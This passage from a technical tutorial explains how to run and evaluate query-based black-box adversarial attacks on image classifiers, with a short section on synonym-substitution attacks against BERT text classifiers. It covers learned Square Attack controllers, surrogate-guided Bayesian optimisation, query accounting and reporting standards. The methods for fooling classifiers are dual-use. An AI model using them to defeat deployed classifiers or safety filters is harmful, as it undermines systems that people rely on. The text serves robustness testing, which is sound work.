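where rₜ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how slowly old results fade. In simulations with a constant success rate, the network reduced the squares more slowly when the rate was high. This makes sense, because there is little reason to turn to fine detail while large changes still work.

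Under an ℓ∞ limit there are eight possible colours, since each of the three channels can go up or down. The colour network scores each one from the time and that colour's own success rate, and converts the scores into probabilities. The attack then draws colour c with probability

p_min + (1 − 8p_min) × P(c)

where P(c) is the network's probability. This is a defensive mixture in which a share 8p_min of the draws is uniform, so a colour that fails in a few early draws still gets more trials.

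Training the controller requires a model whose gradients the tester can compute. Yatsura and colleagues used a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 because an attacker could train one with little compute. They ran Square Attack on it for 1,000 queries on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and repeated this ten times. This took ten million evaluations, none of them on the tested classifier. They trained the controller's networks to maximize the immediate increase in loss from each square, because tracing its effect through hundreds of later steps would have made the training signal too noisy. As a result, the controller isn't trained to accept a small gain now for a larger one later.

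Across the 16 CIFAR-10 networks, the controller reduced accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of the two timetables at 500 queries, 3.9 at 1,000, 1.6 at 2,500 and 0.4 at 5,000. At 5,000 queries, it was slightly worse on one network.

The same controller worked on data it was not trained on. On a robust CIFAR-100 network, it reduced accuracy to 42.6% after 500 queries, compared with 47.5% for the better timetable. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced accuracy to 45.8% after 5,000 queries, compared with 48.1%. The largest gains came in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50 with 2,500 queries, Square Attack failed to produce the target label for 62.5% of all images, and the controller cut this to 27.8%. The only baseline in this comparison was the original timetable, so part of the gain may come from that timetable being poorly suited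 to targeted attacks.

The controller probably transfers so well because its inputs are the time and the success rates, with nothing about pixels, classes or image size. It can therefore respond to a new classifier as long as success has the same meaning there.

Most of the early gain came from the width network. In an ablation on another robust CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after 500 queries was 80.0% with the better timetable and 76.9% with the width network alone. Adding the colour network didn't change that result. After 5,000 queries, though, the width network reached 67.6%, no better than the original timetable's 67.5%, and adding the colour network lowered accuracy to 67.2%.

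On one network, the controller sampled black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. Black and white squares change brightness without changing colour differences, so this preference fits Liu and colleagues' finding, from wave-pattern tests, that classifiers are more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

### The surrogate's loss as a first guess

A surrogate's gradient describes how its loss changes near one image. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the surrogate's loss at every image the attack might reach as a prior, then corrects this prior with the tested classifier's answers.

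Their method, prior-guided Bayesian optimisation (P-BO), builds on *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model of the loss to choose each query. The model is usually a *Gaussian process*, defined by a prior mean, which is the predicted loss at each image before any query, and a kernel, a formula for how strongly the losses at two images are assumed to be correlated. Each answer moves the predictions at nearby images towards the measured loss and reduces the model's uncertainty there. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sets the prior mean to zero, whereas P-BO sets it to the surrogate's loss f′ multiplied by a coefficient λ.

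1. *Start* with ten random images inside the permitted alteration, and query them.
2. *Rescale* the measured losses, and the surrogate's losses on the same images, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. *Choose λ* to fit the answers so far.
4. *Update the model.* Its prediction at an image is λ times the surrogate's loss there, plus a correction learned from the errors at the images already queried.
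5. *Choose the next image* by maximising the predicted loss plus three times its standard deviation. The second term sends some queries to images about which the model is uncertain. This calculation needs no queries.
6. *Query* that image and return to step 2.

Let y be the list of measured losses, y′ the surrogate's losses on the same images, and K the matrix of kernel values between them. The predicted mean is

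μ(x) = λf′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the images already queried. With λ = 1, the model only has to learn the difference between the two classifiers. If they were identical, it would be right everywhere before the first query.

### Why a bad first guess can be worse than none

Cheng and colleagues bounded the method's *regret*, the amount by which each query's loss falls short of the highest possible loss, added up over T queries. With λ = 1, the regret is at most

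‖f − f′‖ × √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + σ⁻²))

Here f is the tested classifier's loss, γ_T depends on the kernel and the number of queries, and σ is a noise level that the proof assumes in the model for technical reasons. The norm measures a function's size and roughness. Without a prior, ‖f‖ replaces ‖f − f′‖, so a surrogate improves the bound only if subtracting its loss f′ from f reduces the norm.

This condition is hard to meet. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two linear losses with gradients of length 1. Subtracting one loss from the other leaves a shorter gradient only if the cosine between the two gradients is more than 0.5. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space almost never have a cosine that large.

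The remedy is to scale the surrogate. The coefficient that makes ‖f − λf′‖ smallest is

λ* = ⟨f, f′⟩ / ‖f′‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product that belongs to the norm. At this value the squared norm is ‖f‖² − ⟨f, f′⟩²/‖f′‖², which cannot exceed ‖f‖². There is a simpler way to see why. Setting λ to zero is always allowed and gives the bound without a prior, so the best λ cannot do worse. It can also be negative, if the surrogate's loss tends to rise where the tested classifier's falls.

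If the two losses have equal norms, λ* is the cosine between them under this inner product. The next table gives the bound in this case, relative to a value of 1 with no prior.

| Cosine between losses | Bound with λ = 1 | Bound with λ* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.995 |

The tester cannot compute λ*, because it depends on the tested classifier's loss at every image. P-BO estimates it by choosing the λ that makes the answers most probable under the model. For a fixed kernel, this has a simple solution:

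λ = y′ᵀK⁻¹y / y′ᵀK⁻¹y′

P-BO estimates the coefficient by regressing the measured losses on the surrogate's losses, allowing for images that are close together. The guarantee covers the ideal coefficient, not this estimate. Cheng and colleagues warn that the estimate can be coarse when there are few answers, because it relies on the smoothest function that fits the answers so far, and the true function may be much rougher.

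### What the coefficient changed

The ablation compares λ = 0, λ = 1 and the estimated λ*. All attacks are untargeted and use an ℓ∞ limit and at most 1,000 queries per image. ResNet-50 classifies CIFAR-10 images, and its surrogate is a Wide ResNet. The other classifiers are ImageNet models, and their surrogate is ResNet-152. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

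| Coefficient | ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no surrogate) | 99.6%; 83 | 89.2%; 169 | 97.8%; 133 | 77.5%; 219 |
| 1 | 99.9%; 16 | 60.8%; 186 | 78.7%; 136 | 43.9%; 223 |
| Estimated λ* | 100.0%; 15 | 91.4%; 115 | 98.7%; 95 | 83.6%; 189 |

A fixed coefficient of λ = 1 worked very well on CIFAR-10 but very badly on ImageNet, where the attack failed on 19 to 34 more images in every 100 than it did without a surrogate. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed the problem. The estimated coefficients are consistent with this result, averaging about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet by the fifth round. If the rescaled losses have similar norms, then according to the table of bounds, λ = 1 should be nearly ideal on CIFAR-10 and worse than using no surrogate on ImageNet.

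Adapting λ also helped when the surrogate was adversarially trained and the target was an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. With λ fixed at 1, the attack took an average of 84 queries, no better than the 83 it took without a surrogate. Estimating λ reduced the average to 66, though the attack had needed only 15 with an ordinary surrogate.

To measure what the answers contribute, Cheng and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that ignored them and chose images from the surrogate's loss alone. In a reduced search space on Inception-v3, this version succeeded on 39.8% of images with a median of two queries, while P-BO succeeded on 94.4% with a median of 45. The surrogate's guesses tend to work at once or not at all, and the attack needs the answers to succeed on the remaining images.

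Much of P-BO's lead over other attacks comes from Bayesian optimisation itself. Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate succeeded on 89.2% of images against Inception-v3, while P-RGF reached only 72.9% with the ResNet-152 surrogate. Comparing only P-BO and P-RGF would therefore greatly overstate the value of using the surrogate's whole loss.

### Priors that fade on a timetable

When measuring a prior's quality is too difficult, the tester can reduce its influence as the attack goes on. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, did this for Bayesian optimisation. They were interested in choosing settings for training neural networks, where people often know roughly which values work. Their method takes a probability distribution π(x) for the location of the best setting. It multiplies the usual score of each candidate x in round n by

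π(x)^(β/n)

where β expresses the user's confidence. Suppose π is 100 times as high in one region as in another, and β is 10. In round 10, the prior multiplies the first region's relative score by 100. In round 100 the factor is 1.6, and in round 1,000 it is 1.05. Without the division by n, it would stay at 100^β for ever, and Hvarfner and colleagues point out that a poor prior would then slow the search permanently.

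They require π to be positive everywhere, so that no candidate is ruled out. They prove that with expected improvement, a standard scoring rule, the search converges at its usual rate whatever the prior. In a one-dimensional example with the prior well away from the optimum, the search first explored around the prior and had begun to move away by the eighth round. But the guarantee applies to the long run, and an attack with 100 queries may end before the prior's influence has faded.

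Cheng and colleagues turned πBO into an attack by centring π on an adversarial example made on the surrogate. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, it needed a median of 12 queries, compared with 44 for Bayesian optimisation without a prior and 11 for P-BO. But its average was 78, hardly better than the 83 without a prior and far worse than P-BO's 15. A prior about one location helps a great deal if that location is right, but if it is wrong, πBO gets little more from the surrogate, whereas P-BO can still use the surrogate's loss elsewhere.

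The same idea suits a simple mixture of biased and blind draws. Suppose the first ten draws are all biased, and after that the nth draw is biased with probability 10/n. Over 10,000 queries, the attack makes only about 79 biased draws, so a useless prior wastes less than 1% of the queries, compared with half under an equal mixture. However, the attack also makes little use of a good prior. If each biased draw succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 79 biased draws is only 55%.

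A timetable sets the bias the same way whether the prior is good or bad, so it is better to measure the prior's quality when the answers make that possible. Recent attacks such as Prior-OPT (2025) and the Adversarial Scenario Attack (2026) also adjust to the answers instead of following a timetable.

### What adaptation costs

The running gradient estimate takes no extra queries, because estimating a gradient from scratch would also need the two answers that correct it. The learned controller also adds none, since Square Attack already checks whether each square helped. Both have settings that someone must choose beforehand, and this can take effort that the query count leaves out. For the bandit attack on Inception-v3, Ilyas and colleagues ended up with a learning rate of 100 under the ℓ∞ limit and 0.1 under the ℓ2 limit.

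P-BO starts with ten random queries, which made up almost all of its median of 11 queries on CIFAR-10. On at least half the images, the attack had succeeded by the first query it chose with the surrogate. A tester with a very small query budget can send the surrogate's own adversarial example first and begin the random queries only if it fails. This adds one query on the images where the example fails.

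Computing time is another constraint, because the standard way to fit a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of answers. Doubling the queries makes each fit take eight times as long, so this approach suits attacks with hundreds of queries much better than attacks with tens of thousands.

If the attack has to compare biased and blind draws, it must use some of its queries on blind ones, and a clear result takes a long time when successes are rare. An attack that ends at its first success can't learn the weight from successes, so it needs a more frequent signal, such as a change in the loss or the acceptance of a sideways step.

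### When adaptation fails

With too few queries, the answers may not correct the bias well. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, which allowed only 1,000 queries per image, the bandit attack without tiles had a higher success rate than NES on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 (92.0% to 79.9%) but a lower one on the ImageNet Inception-v3 (45.8% to 53.6%). An Inception-v3 image has 87 times as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, so 500 pairs of answers reveal far less of its gradient. Settings meant for longer runs may also have hurt the attack. Tiles, which leave fewer numbers to learn, raised its success rate on Inception-v3 to 60.3%.

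The colour network in Square Attack has a similar problem. With 500 queries, each of the eight colours gets about 60 trials, and adding the network to the original timetable made the attack slightly weaker. In P-BO, the uncertainty affects λ. If the ten starting images gave independent answers and the true coefficient were 0.4, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.3. A cautious tester could start λ near zero, or near its typical value on controlled models, and adjust it gradually as answers come in.

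Some classifiers add random noise or randomly transform each input, so the same image can get a different score each time. Suppose this noise is much larger than the real effect of a square, and Square Attack stores the highest loss it has recorded. The nth query then exceeds all earlier losses only by luck, with probability 1/n. After 100 queries, about one square in 100 appears to succeed. The width network shrinks the squares when the success rate is low, even though the noise is the cause here.

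Noise distorts the statistical model in P-BO because Cheng and colleagues assume that the answers are exact, so the model's predictions must pass through every one of them. If noise gives two nearly identical images different losses, the model fits a steep slope between them. The usual correction is to add the noise variance to the diagonal of K, as the Gaussian process in Hvarfner and colleagues' method does. The tester can estimate this variance by sending one image several times. Averaging m answers for each image also works, but it multiplies the number of queries by m and reduces the noise by a factor of only √m.

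Yatsura and colleagues trained their controller on attacks of 1,000 queries, during which the time input rises from 0 to 0.26. In an attack of 5,000 queries it reaches 1, so the controller is extrapolating for most of that range. This may be one reason its advantage shrinks at larger budgets, though the attacks also have less room to differ as accuracy approaches its minimum. In untargeted attacks on the undefended ImageNet Inception-v3, the controller was better than the original timetable at 500 queries. It was slightly worse at 2,500 (2.6% of images still classified correctly, compared with 2.3%) and at 5,000 (1.3% compared with 1.0%), but these two differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

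The evidence is clearer when the norm changes. Yatsura and colleagues used the ℓ∞ width network in ℓ2 attacks on five robust CIFAR-10 networks, with uniform colours. It did slightly better than AutoAttack's timetable on all five at 500 queries, but slightly worse on all five at 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. They then trained a new width network for the ℓ2 limit, which, combined with the colour network, beat AutoAttack's timetable with the same colour network at every budget. Testers who borrow a controller therefore have good reason to try it first on a model they control, with the same norm and the full query budget.

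## What the result of a biased attack says about the classifier

When a biased attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer, it proves that an adversarial example exists within the stated limits, even if the prior was unsound and the attack succeeded by luck. When the attack fails, the tester learns only that this search, with this bias and this budget, found nothing.

The attack's success rate is a lower limit on the share of test images that have an adversarial example. The smallest alteration the attack found for an image is an upper limit on the smallest one that would fool the classifier.

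A tester can confirm a success with one more query that sends the image in the form the classifier would receive. Attacks usually calculate colour values as fractions, but most image files store only 256 levels per channel, so rounding can undo a change that barely crossed the decision boundary. If the classifier adds random noise, the tester has to send the image several times and report how often the answer is wrong.

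When an attack fails, no single query can confirm that the classifier is robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence works only if no attack can get past it. They give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A good bias raises that chance, but a bad one can lower it below that of random testing.

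### How a wrong bias makes a weak classifier look robust

Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 images correctly, and each has an adversarial example within the limits for 60 of them. The attack succeeds on 55 images against the first classifier and 10 against the second, solely because the tester's surrogate closely resembles the first but not the second. The tester would report that the first classifier withstands the attack on 45% of images and the second on 90%, although they are equally vulnerable.

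Ma and colleagues' surrogate-only attack on GC ViT, for example, had a final success rate of 12.7%, which could lead a tester to conclude that the classifier resists targeted attacks on 87% of images. Sign-OPT succeeded on 61.2%, so the true figure is at most 39%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a common test for whether an attack has run long enough, which is to double the number of iterations and check that the success rate does not rise. This test would not have caught the problem here, because the surrogate-only attack had stalled after about 2,000 queries. The success rate levels off both when a search has found everything there is to find and when it has run out of useful directions, so the tester also needs a run with a different support.

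Another check is to relax the limit on how much an attack can alter the image. Carlini and colleagues expect every attack to reach 100% success when there is no limit, since it could replace the image with one from another class. Even an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attack turn any image plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing at that limit. If a biased attack still fails under these conditions, the problem is in the attack.

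They also advise testing a new attack on a model known to be weak. If the attack uses a surrogate, this model should differ from the surrogate in design and training. Otherwise the attack may succeed only because the two models are similar.

### Why evaluation suites combine attacks

White-box attacks can also make a weak classifier look robust. Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Multiplying every raw score by 1,000 does not change any of its decisions. But it can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to follow.

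One CIFAR-10 classifier had a gradient of zero at almost every colour value. Dividing its raw scores by a constant made the attack much more effective at finding adversarial examples that already existed.

Croce and Hein's suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks to reduce this risk. Three of them use gradients:

- a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and uses the usual loss
- a second version of it, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn and uses a loss that rescaling does not affect
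- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label.

The fourth attack is Square Attack, run once with 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. It is biased towards square patches, but the other three attacks are not. The suite is useful because its attacks tend to fail for different reasons.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed defences. In all but two cases, it measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. They present the suite as a minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images for each model.

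A tester who can only send queries cannot run the three gradient attacks on the tested classifier. A reasonable substitute would combine Square Attack, a label-only attack, a surrogate-based attack and an unbiased control run. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, and warn that several nearly identical attacks add little. Two attacks that depend on the same surrogate may miss the same adversarial examples.

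A tester should combine the attacks' results image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Each alone leaves the classifier with 60% accuracy, but together they leave it with 30%, so reporting only one would miss 30 vulnerable images. The tester also has to add the two attacks' query budgets, because the combined result uses both.

If the tester has the weights, Square Attack can reveal a problem with the gradient attacks. White-box attacks have more information, so they should succeed on nearly every image where a black-box attack does. If Square Attack succeeds on many images where the white-box attacks fail, the classifier is probably masking its gradients. A classifier that responds randomly can instead make Square Attack unreliable. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did poorly against such models.

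### Counting the queries

A biased attack can look cheap because the count starts only when the search does. If the tester used the tested classifier to tune the attack, fit a surrogate or find a starting image, those queries are part of the cost too. The full cost per image is

(T + F)/N + S + Q

where T is the number of queries spent on tuning, F the number spent on fitting the surrogate, and N the number of images attacked. S and Q are the average numbers of queries per image for finding a starting point and for the search itself.

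For example, trying five bias weights on 20 images, with 10,000 queries per attack, takes a million queries. If the tester then attacks 1,000 images, that adds 1,000 queries per image. Fitting a surrogate can take even more. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) cites a method for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier from its answers that needs at least four million queries. If the copy saves 2,000 queries per image, the tester must attack at least 2,000 images to recover the queries used to make it. Using a public model as the surrogate avoids these queries, but the tester should still report having access to one.

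Calculations on a model the tester controls use computing time instead of queries, so they should be reported separately. Suya and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks can depend on which of the two is measured. They compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3, RayS and an attack that used Bayesian optimisation. The Bayesian attack had a higher success rate for the same small number of queries, but RayS had a much higher success rate for the same computing time.

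Average query counts can also mislead if they include only successful attempts. Suppose attacks A and B each have a budget of 10,000 queries per image and run on the same 100 images, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. A succeeds on every easy image after 500 queries and fails on every hard one. B succeeds on every easy image after 400 queries and on 35 of the hard ones after 4,000 queries each. B's average over its successes is about 1,726 queries, compared with 500 for A, even though B is faster on the easy images and succeeds on more of the hard ones.

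| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful images | 60 | 95 |
| Average queries, successes only | 500 | 1,726 |
| Average queries, images on which both succeed | 500 | 400 |
| Average queries, all images, failures counted as 10,000 | 4,300 | 2,140 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 7,167 | 2,253 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, but its average over successes is more than three times as high, and therefore worse, because it includes difficult images where A fails. Ilyas and colleagues' bandit attack had a milder version of this problem when compared with NES.

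A plot of the success rate against the number of queries avoids the flaws of a single average. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries makes the average depend on the budget, and comparing attacks only on the images where they all succeed ignores the hard images. If there is room for only one number, total queries per success suits a tester who pays for each query.

### Giving the competing attack the same knowledge

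Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and classified them by whether the attacker can send queries, what the answers contain, and how much relevant data the attacker has. Papers often compared a new attack with older ones that had less information.

One such attack, ODS-RGF, uses surrogates to choose its search directions. Its developers compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues built a simple competitor that used the same four surrogates as ODS-RGF. This attack first makes an adversarial example on the surrogates and tries it on the tested classifier. If the example fails, the attack runs ordinary Square Attack.

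| Attack | Use of surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | To choose search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | To make the first candidate | 100% | 117 |

In the first comparison, ODS-RGF appears almost twice as efficient as Square Attack, but when both have surrogates, it needs more than ten times as many queries. If the images on which the first candidate failed each took the usual 2,317 queries, that candidate must have worked on about 95% of images, which means that most of the surrogates' benefit was available before any biased search began.

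Suya and colleagues do not say whether the averages include failed attacks. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the combined attack never failed and counting ODS-RGF's failures could only raise its average.

A tester with a surrogate needs to compare the biased attack with two other runs. The first is an unbiased control, which measures what the bias adds to the search. The second tries a transferred example first and then searches without bias, which shows whether the surrogate is more useful for supplying that example than for biasing the search.

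The comparison should also include attacks that use less information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a targeted setting in which the classifier returns only its top class and that class's score. Their version easily beat NES, the previous best attack designed for this setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, did better still at most query budgets.

The test must also be hard enough to distinguish the attacks. Against an undefended Inception-v3, Square Attack's first random pattern already succeeded on about 35% of images, so any attack that starts this way would succeed on those images with very few queries. Suya and colleagues recommend adding targeted attacks, smaller limits and adversarially trained classifiers, where the ranking can differ.

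### Whether a found example counts

When an attack changes the classifier's prediction, the new prediction is an error only if the image's correct label is still the same. Norm limits are meant to ensure this, but they restrict the size of a change, not its appearance. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit after ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

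The same ℓ2 limit allows both barely visible and obvious changes. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Guo and colleagues' threshold of 12.27 allows an attack to change every colour value by about 0.03, or to turn a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white.

A bias can push the search towards visible alterations. Suppose an attack changes every colour value in a square of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.05. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the average brightness of the square typically changes by only 0.001. If all the signs are the same, it changes by 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is identical, but the second alteration is a visible tinted patch. Smooth noise and large squares reduce the number of queries by making broad changes like this, so part of the reduction may come from making the alterations more noticeable.

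Whether visibility matters depends on what the test is for. A classifier that labels a photograph of a dog "lipstick" is wrong even if the photograph has a visible patch on it. But the example does not support a claim that people would not notice the change. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection the change does not need to be small, as long as the program still does its harmful work.

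Changing even one word of a text can change its correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. TextFooler represents each word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists, and accepts a replacement if the two words' lists are similar enough. This similarity test is a prior about which changes preserve meaning.

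TextFooler's prior was too permissive, allowing substitutions that changed a text's meaning. In one film review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text. People rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed, and the average was 3.28.

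Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for words and whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. They applied these rules at every step of the search, so the attack could look for another replacement whenever one failed. The classifiers they tested were versions of BERT, a widely used language model.

| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules |
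|---|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing only the word-similarity threshold raised the success rates back to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar checker raised them by less than two percentage points. Most of the original successes therefore depended on replacement words that were not close enough in meaning to the originals. The stricter rules probably also reject some good replacements, so the lower rates do not prove that the remaining texts have no valid adversarial examples.

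The rules also affected which attack looked better. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an earlier method, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones. With 1,000 texts, the first gap is too large to be chance, but the second could be. GeneticAttack also used more than 40 times as many queries, so a tester who can make only a limited number might still prefer TextFooler's search.

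For images, a tester can mix altered and unaltered pictures, show them to people who do not know which are which, and ask what each one contains. If the tester discards invalid examples only after the attack, the success rate may be too low, because an attack that stopped at an invalid example might have found a valid one had it continued. Enforcing the validity rule during the search, as Morris and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

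### From biased draws to a failure rate

A tester may find that 8% of biased draws produce a wrong answer. This says almost nothing about how often the classifier will fail in normal use, because the tester chose those draws for being likely to cause failures. To estimate the normal failure rate, the tester needs to know how often each input x occurs in use, p(x), and how often the test draws it, q(x). The estimate from n draws is

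P̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the ith draw causes a failure and 0 if it does not. This is importance sampling again, with the ratio p/q as the *importance weight*. The weight reduces the influence of inputs that the test draws too often and increases the influence of those it draws too rarely.

Suppose a camera takes 98% of its pictures in clear weather and 2% in fog. The tester suspects that fog causes errors, so 80% of the 10,000 test pictures show fog.

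| Weather | Share in use | Share of test | Test pictures | Failures | Importance weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 98% | 20% | 2,000 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Fog | 2% | 80% | 8,000 | 800 | 0.025 |

The raw failure rate is 802 out of 10,000, or about 8%. The weighted estimate is (2 × 4.9 + 800 × 0.025)/10,000, or about 0.3%. Quoting the raw rate would make the classifier look 27 times as unreliable as it is.

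Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used this method to test two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The median humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, so ordinary testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

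A neural network predicted the risk of failure, f(x), from the shape of the track or the starting pose, and its predictions biased the tests. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the network learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions.

To find a failure quickly, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the agent failed. The median driving agent failed after 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the median humanoid after 33 instead of 110,000. Treating one failure in 33 episodes as the humanoid's normal failure rate would overstate that rate by a factor of more than 3,000.

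To estimate the normal rate, they sampled less aggressively:

1. Draw a starting condition as it would occur in normal use.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x), or draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f(x) over many ordinary draws. This average costs little, because it only requires the network's predictions.

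This is the weighting formula with q proportional to p√f. The square root gives the least variable estimate when f is accurate and attacks from the same start can either succeed or fail. A start with 10,000 times the risk of another gets only 100 times the boost.

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

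The method can give a badly wrong result if the bias gives real failures too little probability. In the camera example, suppose 1% of pictures in use, previously counted as clear, have glare from a low sun, and the classifier fails on a fifth of these. Glare adds 0.2 percentage points to the true failure rate, bringing it to about 0.5%. But the tester has not thought of glare, so only one test picture in 100,000 shows it.

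In 98% of tests with 10,000 pictures, the tester will see no failures from glare and will estimate a failure rate of about 0.3%. In the other 2%, a single glare failure with an importance weight of 1,000 will add ten percentage points to the estimate. It is correct on average, but almost every test gives an estimate that is too low or far too high. If the sampling method can never draw pictures with glare, even the average is wrong, and more draws won't help.

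Uesato and colleagues warn that if the network underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, the estimated failure rate will vary widely and will often be too low when the sample is small. They expected the problem to be limited because the network had learned from weaker agents and so tended to overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they also used a network that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any it has seen. But neither measure is enough if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker ones did not.

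A further safeguard is to run an ordinary test alongside the biased one, and to use the ordinary estimate if the ordinary test finds at least several failures. This takes at most about twice as many episodes as the ordinary test alone. Defensive sampling offers similar protection. If a tenth of the camera tests came from normal use, the importance weight for glare would fall to about 10, and the tester would expect two glare failures in 10,000 pictures.

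For most adversarial attacks, the formula cannot give a failure rate because there is no meaningful p(x). For example, we don't know how often a camera would produce a given pattern of Perlin noise. If the concern is a deliberate attacker, who chooses the input, the relevant measure is the share of images on which an attack succeeds within a realistic budget, not how often the input occurs in normal use.

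### What to report

A reader can judge a biased attack only if its report includes enough detail to separate the classifier's weaknesses from the attack's.

1. *The prior and its source.* State the belief, the evidence for it, and any data or surrogate models behind it. Give each surrogate's architecture and training, and say whether its training data overlaps with that of the tested classifier.
2. *The bias weight.* Give its value and what it measures, such as the share of biased draws or the length of an added vector. Explain how it was chosen and whether it changed during the attack.
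3. *The support.* Describe the alterations that the attack could not produce. Give the norm limit and any rule for keeping the right answer unchanged, with the share of successes that people judged valid.
4. *The budget.* Report the limit per image and the success rate at several smaller budgets. List the queries used for tuning, fitting surrogates and finding starting images, and say how the averages treat failures. Give the computing time separately.
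5. *The control run.* Report the unbiased attack on the same images with the same budget, including the images on which only one of the two succeeded. If there is a surrogate, add the run that tries a transferred example first. If the biased attack did badly, include the results of the diagnostic checks on its draws.
6. *Several seeds.* Repeat both runs with different random numbers and give the range of results. Do not count an image as a success because one of the runs succeeded unless the budget includes them all. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time on an image has a 92% chance of at least one success in five independent runs, but it may use five times as many queries.
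7. *Results for each group.* Break the results down by class, image type and whether the surrogate gave the right label, with the number of images in each group. If the attack fails on all 20 images in a group, its true success rate there could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence limit.
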